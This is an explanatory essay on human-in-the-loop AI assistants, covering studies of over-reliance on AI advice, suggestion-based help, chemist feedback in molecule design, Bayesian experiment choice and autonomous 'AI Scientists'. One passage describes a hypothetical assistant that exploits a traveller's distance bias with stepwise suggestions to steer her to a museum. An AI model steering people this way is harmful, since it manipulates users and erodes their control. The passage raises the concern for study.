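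People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot they had told to argue for right or wrong answers. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to follow a consistently right chatbot 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded participants 48 per cent of the time and the right one 38 per cent. In the first experiment, participants who were less sure of their original answer were easier to persuade.

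That is a problem for an assistant meant for people who are unsure what they want and have no known right answer to check its advice against. They have some protection, since a chemist, for example, can recognise many bad molecules on sight. The bare suggestions in De Peuter and Kaski's experiments are also probably less persuasive than a conversation, since in another of Jones's experiments a chatbot that argued its case was substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint. But De Peuter and Kaski propose that future assistants add information designed to convince the person, which could weaken this protection.

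Over-reliance also distorts what the assistant learns. Suppose a traveller dislikes museums but accepts one because an AI suggested it. An assistant that began with even odds and used the switching rule above, with β at 2, would put the probability that she likes museums at 0.88. It would then suggest more museums, and each time she accepted one it would become more confident. De Peuter and Kaski propose including such tendencies among the biases that the assistant infers. That would make the assistant more cautious, but it still couldn't learn anything about a person's goal from their acceptances if they accept everything.

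Giving people more information may not solve the problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting AI advice. People overrode wrong advice 43.8 per cent of the time in one version and 35.4 per cent in another. They also overrode correct advice more often in the first version, so the presentation changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they could tell when it was wrong.

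Raising the stakes had more effect in the five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). Access to advice that was usually wrong nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer. With nothing at stake, people with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right than people without it. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people relied on the AI less and overrode it more often.

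People don't always follow advice blindly, either. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), simple strategy tips improved participants' results in a game. Participants combined the tips with their own experience and discovered strategies beyond those in the tips. A general tip may leave more room for judgement than advice to take a specific action.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tests a design that does not depend on people knowing when to trust the AI. The AI removes some of the available actions, and the person chooses from the rest. Based on a study of 1,600 people playing a wildfire game, the paper concludes that a person and an AI working this way can do better than either alone. But the goal of the game was known, and if a person's goal were tacit, the assistant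 might remove the option they would have wanted.

### Good advice can also do harm

Advice can leave a person worse off even when every suggestion is correct. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives an example with two forks. Going left at the first fork always earns 0.5, and going right leads to the second, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. An inexperienced user goes left and earns 0.5, but would choose at random at the second fork.

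The best plan is to go right twice, so an assistant that ignores the user's habits suggests that. If she accepts each suggestion only a quarter of the time, she sometimes goes right at the first fork and then ignores the advice at the second. Her average reward falls to 0.44, less than she would have earned with no help. In this example, the advice helps only if she accepts more than half the suggestions.

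Dieckow and Murena address this by having the assistant plan for what the user will do after each suggestion, as De Peuter and Kaski's assistant does. They proved that the best suggestions of this kind never leave the user worse off if the assistant knows how she acts alone and how likely she is to accept. In their simulations, performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated her willingness to accept. They have not yet tested the method on people.

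Predicting people's reactions can help in practice. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, paired people with AI partners in a game where both had to reach matching goals without talking. The pairs did better when the AI accounted for what its movements would lead the person to believe about its goal.

De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with an accurate user model could also exploit someone's biases to weaken their control. Take the traveller who never considers anything more than 500 metres from her route. An assistant could get her to a distant museum by first suggesting a café 400 metres away, then a shop 400 metres beyond it, and then the museum. This is a considerate way round her bias if she loves museums, but it is manipulation, even if she approves every step, when the assistant has misread her goal or its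 owner earns a commission on museum tickets.

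## Assistants for scientific research

Kaski's group builds its assistants for scientists around the *design-build-test-learn cycle*. A team designs a candidate, such as a molecule or an enzyme, builds it, tests it, and uses the result to design the next one. Drug chemists call their version design-make-test-analyse.

An expert can contribute to this cycle by stating the objective, judging candidates before anyone builds them, or choosing the next experiment. The group has studied all three, most fully in drug design, where its studies use REINVENT, an open-source program that searches for high-scoring molecules and writes them as text strings.

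### Learning the scoring rule from a chemist's answers

A chemist normally writes REINVENT's scoring rule by hand, looks at the molecules that come out, and adjusts the rule until they improve. *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* (Sundin, Voronov and colleagues, 2022) replaces the manual adjustment with questions. The chemist lists the properties that matter, such as molecular weight, rates the importance of each, and guesses an acceptable range. The assistant then shows molecules to the chemist, who says only whether each one suits her purpose.

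Each property has a score between 0 and 1, which is high inside the acceptable range and falls smoothly outside it. The total score of a molecule x is a weighted product:

S(x) = φ₁(x)^w₁ × φ₂(x)^w₂ × …

Here φ₁ is the score for one property and w₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to one. If two equally weighted properties score 0.9 and 0.4, the total is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. In the user model, this total is the probability that the chemist will answer "good". Each answer updates the probabilities of the possible ranges through Bayes' rule, and REINVENT uses the updated ranges to generate the next batch.

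In the main test, a published formula for drug-likeness stood in for the chemist. The assistant began with poor guesses for seven properties, and the molecules improved after each of two rounds of 110 answers. However, the significance test compared them with molecules that REINVENT generated without a scoring rule, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the answers. The method also assumes that the chemist's goal stays the same, an assumption Kaski rejects in his own account of research.

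Sundin and colleagues also tried asking for knowledge instead of preferences, specifically how likely a molecule was to act on DRD2, a dopamine receptor in the brain. The assistant fitted a statistical model to the answers, and REINVENT used that model's predictions as its score. A separate predictor, trained on a large public database, simulated the chemist and graded the final molecules. On average, the molecules' mean activity reached 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 after fewer than 70 answers, and came close to 0.8 after fewer than 170.

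One real medicinal chemist, a co-author of the paper, then completed three runs of 100 answers each. Mean activity rose from 0.18 to 0.52. In the best run it rose from 0.33 to 0.85, but another run did not improve because its randomly chosen starting molecules were poor. Sundin and co-authors credit the fellowship's grant, along with AstraZeneca and the Academy of Finland.

### When the chemist answers a different question

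A search program can exploit errors in a prediction as easily as gaps in a goal. In *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024) trained a predictor of DRD2 activity on only 240 molecules, built around two core structures. The search program REINVENT then found molecules that the predictor scored at 0.93 on average, but a reference model used in place of laboratory tests scored the same molecules at 0.50.

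Nahal and colleagues asked chemists to correct the predictor. After each run, the assistant picked the molecules for which a chemist's answers would, by its estimate, most reduce its uncertainty about the 1,000 most promising candidates. The chemist used a slider marked from 0 to 100 to show how strongly they agreed that a molecule was active. A setting of 40, for example, counted as "inactive" with a weight of 0.6. The assistant retrained the predictor on the original data plus these weighted answers, which changed the scores REINVENT was maximising.

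After simulations, three real chemists, again all co-authors, each judged 50 molecules per round for three rounds. The table gives the averages for the 500 best-scoring molecules.

| Measure | No chemist | Chemist 1 | Chemist 2 | Chemist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted DRD2 activity | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Activity according to the reference model | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Mean prediction error | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
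| Drug-likeness | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Difficulty of synthesis (lower is better) | 3.04 | 2.75 | 2.82 | 3.08 |
| Predicted heart safety | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

All three chemists made the predictor more accurate, but only the third clearly made the molecules more active. Nahal and colleagues had asked the first two how much they would "prioritize" a molecule as a DRD2 binder. Chemist 1, who had never worked on DRD2, thought this meant which molecules were worth pursuing, and favoured ones that were stable and could be made. Chemist 2 also misunderstood the question. For chemist 3, the researchers changed it to ask how strongly they agreed with the prediction, and they credit the clearer wording for the better result. But chemist 3 also had more experience in medicinal chemistry, and three chemists are too few to tell whether the wording or the experience made the difference.

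This is a real example of the damage a wrong user model can do. Chemists 1 and 2 were partly telling the assistant what they wanted, but it recorded their answers as facts about a receptor. Their molecules did become easier to make, so their preferences had some effect, but the assistant could not distinguish those preferences from evidence about activity. The paper lists the fellowship as one of several funders.

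### Letting the chemist say what is wrong

A slider cannot show why a chemist dislikes a molecule. *Metis* (Menke, Nahal and colleagues, 2024) describes the interface the chemists in Nahal's study used, which can collect more detail. A chemist can mark fragments she likes, click on atoms she objects to, label the problem, comment on properties of the whole molecule, or draw a better one.

Metis can use this feedback in two ways. It can train a model to predict which molecules she will like, or it can add a term to her original scoring rule f(x):

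S(x) = f(x) + g(x)

The new term g(x) rises with the number of fragments the chemist has marked as good and with similarity to molecules she liked. It falls with disliked fragments and similarity to disliked molecules, and also takes account of size. Metis records the atoms next to the ones she clicked so that it applies a complaint to the right molecules. Otherwise, a chemist who marked only the carbon and oxygen of an unwanted ketone could penalise amides, a different chemical group that contains the same pair.

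Metis still leaves much of the detail in a chemist's feedback unused. A disliked fragment lowers the score by the same rule whatever her reason. Many of her comments on whole-molecule properties do not affect the next run because no program can readily calculate those properties, though Metis stores the comments for training future models. Menke and colleagues demonstrate the software on a fictitious drug project and report no user study, so it is unclear whether detailed feedback produces better molecules than a simple yes or no. Aalto lists *Metis* under a European project and a Finnish one, so it is safer to treat it as related work than as an output of the fellowship.

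### Choosing experiments with a fallible expert

Sundin and colleagues estimate that a chemist can reasonably answer at most about 200 questions. They chose the questions by *Bayesian optimisation*, a method for finding a good option in few trials. The program predicts how good each untried option is, estimates how uncertain that prediction is, and uses both to choose the next trial.

Their version, called Thompson sampling, picks a possible scoring rule at random, with more probable rules given the answers so far more likely to be picked, and shows the chemist the molecule that scores highest under that rule. In an invented example, the program predicts a score of 0.70 for molecule A, give or take 0.05, and 0.50 for molecule B, give or take 0.30. A program that always chose the highest prediction would show A. Thompson sampling would show B about a quarter of the time, because B could turn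 out to be much better.

The program also has to account for how reliable the chemist's answer is. Suppose it predicts an activity of 0.5, with a typical error of 0.2, and the chemist says 0.9. If her answers are typically off by 0.3, the estimate moves to 0.62. A laboratory test that gave 0.9 with a typical error of 0.05 would move it to 0.88. The calculation weights each source by one over its squared error, so even an unreliable chemist's answer has some effect on the estimate.

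When Sundin and colleagues added moderate random errors to the simulated chemist's DRD2 answers, Thompson sampling still beat the other ways of choosing questions. With severe errors, reaching a mean activity of 0.6 took up to 190 answers, and no method was significantly better than another. These errors were random. If a chemist instead overrated every molecule in a familiar family, asking her more questions would reduce the program's uncertainty around a wrong estimate. Sundin and colleagues suggest inferring such biases with cognitive models but did not do so.

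The same mathematics can be used to choose laboratory experiments, with measurements in place of answers. The expert can reject a proposed experiment that looks implausible, as *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) recommends. This lets her use knowledge she cannot write down, though she may also reject a good experiment because it is unfamiliar. Other researchers have tried to limit that risk. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) describes a method by Adachi and colleagues, tested on battery design, with a guarantee against harm from the expert's input. *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (2026) likewise allows that the expert's feedback may not be useful.

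Kaski's fellowship was still supporting work on experimental design in 2026, when *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* credited it alongside Finnish grants. For synthetic biology, also promised in 2021, the news page of his Probabilistic Machine Learning Group at Aalto mostly reports the start of projects. A project to design enzymes received almost €2 million from a Finnish foundation in 2023, and a doctoral student began work on human-in-the-loop experiments in synthetic biology in 2025. The drug-design studies did not test the plans for radiotherapy and digital twins.

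### Experts as a source of missing knowledge

In June 2025 Kaski received an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council for a five-year project separate from the UKRI fellowship. The project is to be a cornerstone of the ELLIS Institute Finland, a new research centre that Kaski directs, according to FCAI's *A revolution for R&D with the missing link of machine learning*.

With the ERC grant, Kaski added a second reason to involve experts. Besides having tacit goals, they have knowledge that is missing from the training data. Machine learning works when new cases resemble the data a model was trained on, but research has to go beyond existing data to produce anything new. Collecting enough new data may be expensive or impossible, so Kaski proposes asking an expert instead, while keeping the expert's workload as small as possible. The expert's answers would be useful even if the assistant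 had a perfect model of the goal.

Nahal's experiment, published six months earlier, shows how this could work. The predictor failed on molecules unlike its 240 examples, and 150 judgements from chemist 3 cut its mean error from 0.42 to 0.10. Making and testing 150 compounds would take much more work. The experiment also shows a limit, since chemist 1 had no specific knowledge of DRD2. Experts also learn from past cases, so there may be nobody with comparable knowledge of a truly new drug target. The argument is strongest for problems that experts know well but the model's examples don't cover.

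It also depends on experiments remaining expensive. If a robotic laboratory could cheaply test 150 molecules overnight, there would be less reason to ask a chemist to guess the results.

### Research with little human input

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding "AI Scientists", systems meant to form hypotheses, design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and interpret the results without continuous human intervention. ARIA's *AI in Science* reports 245 applications, the most for any of the agency's calls. ARIA doubled the programme's budget to £6 million and chose 12 nine-month projects, on subjects including Alzheimer's treatments, materials for displays and battery life.

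Every team has to attempt one problem it expects its system to solve and another it expects the system to struggle with. In *Why we're exploring AI Scientists*, ARIA's technology chief, Rowstron (2025), wanted to know whether such systems can recover from a failed experiment and whether they need people at key decision points. He called success "still a big if", but noted that coding tools had gone from being useful assistants to designing whole systems faster than most people expected.

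In mathematics, AI systems already do much of the research themselves. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Épi*, describe an agent running on OpenAI's models that set 120 records in a few days. Most were for packing shapes into the smallest possible space, and others tightened the known bounds on mathematical constants. The agent ran experiments, abandoned unpromising approaches and returned to earlier ones, while a second model reviewed its progress.

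People still chose the questions and, before each investigation, set the rule for success, including the smallest improvement that would count. In one task, Épi had to fit 34 equal pentagons into the smallest possible triangle, and it reduced the triangle's side from 12.9814 to 12.9756. Once someone has written this goal down, a program can check that the pentagons do not overlap and measure the side, so whether an answer is better does not depend on a mathematician's unstated preferences.

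### Where a person still improves the result

A laboratory can measure whether a molecule acts on DRD2, so an autonomous system could pursue that part of designing a good drug without a chemist. But no laboratory measurement can settle how much activity is worth a given risk. Chemist 3's molecules were more active and more drug-like than those made without a chemist, but their predicted heart safety was lower, at 0.82 compared with 0.91, a difference the paper does not mark as statistically significant. Their combined score was still higher, at 0.77 compared with 0.68, because the scoring rule fixed in advance how much of one property could make up for a loss in another. A chemist might reject that trade-off.

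Even a checkable goal needs some human judgement. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out that a computer can confirm that a proof follows from a formal statement, but people must decide whether the statement captures the problem they meant. They also worry about the volume of work to check. A month after its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, some of which it later revised or withdrew. More capable AI can help with checking, but it can also produce more for people to check.

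Even when a person is needed to set the goal, they may not improve the search. Testing whether they do requires comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that combining capable people with capable AI does not automatically improve performance. In the wildfire game described earlier, the combination could do better than either alone, but the goal there is known.

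The value of expert input in choosing experiments seems to depend on timing. The 2026 bioprocess paper cites a study by Kanarik and colleagues in which expert knowledge sped up Bayesian optimisation during early exploration, while the algorithm alone was more efficient later. This fits Kaski's argument for using experts where data are scarce. It also suggests that an expert should hand over more of the search to the algorithm as results accumulate, provided the goal has stopped changing.

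Nahal and colleagues compared REINVENT with and without a chemist, but not with a chemist designing molecules alone, so their results don't show whether the two together do better than the chemist would. In a simulated task about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, they also found that keeping REINVENT close to its training examples reduced the prediction error more than expert feedback did, although it restricted the search to familiar chemistry.

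Both studies also used a predictive model to score the final molecules. This is a suitable way to assess DRD2 activity, but it cannot show whether the assistant learned what a chemist wanted. To test that directly, the chemist could rate molecules made with and without her feedback, without knowing which were which.
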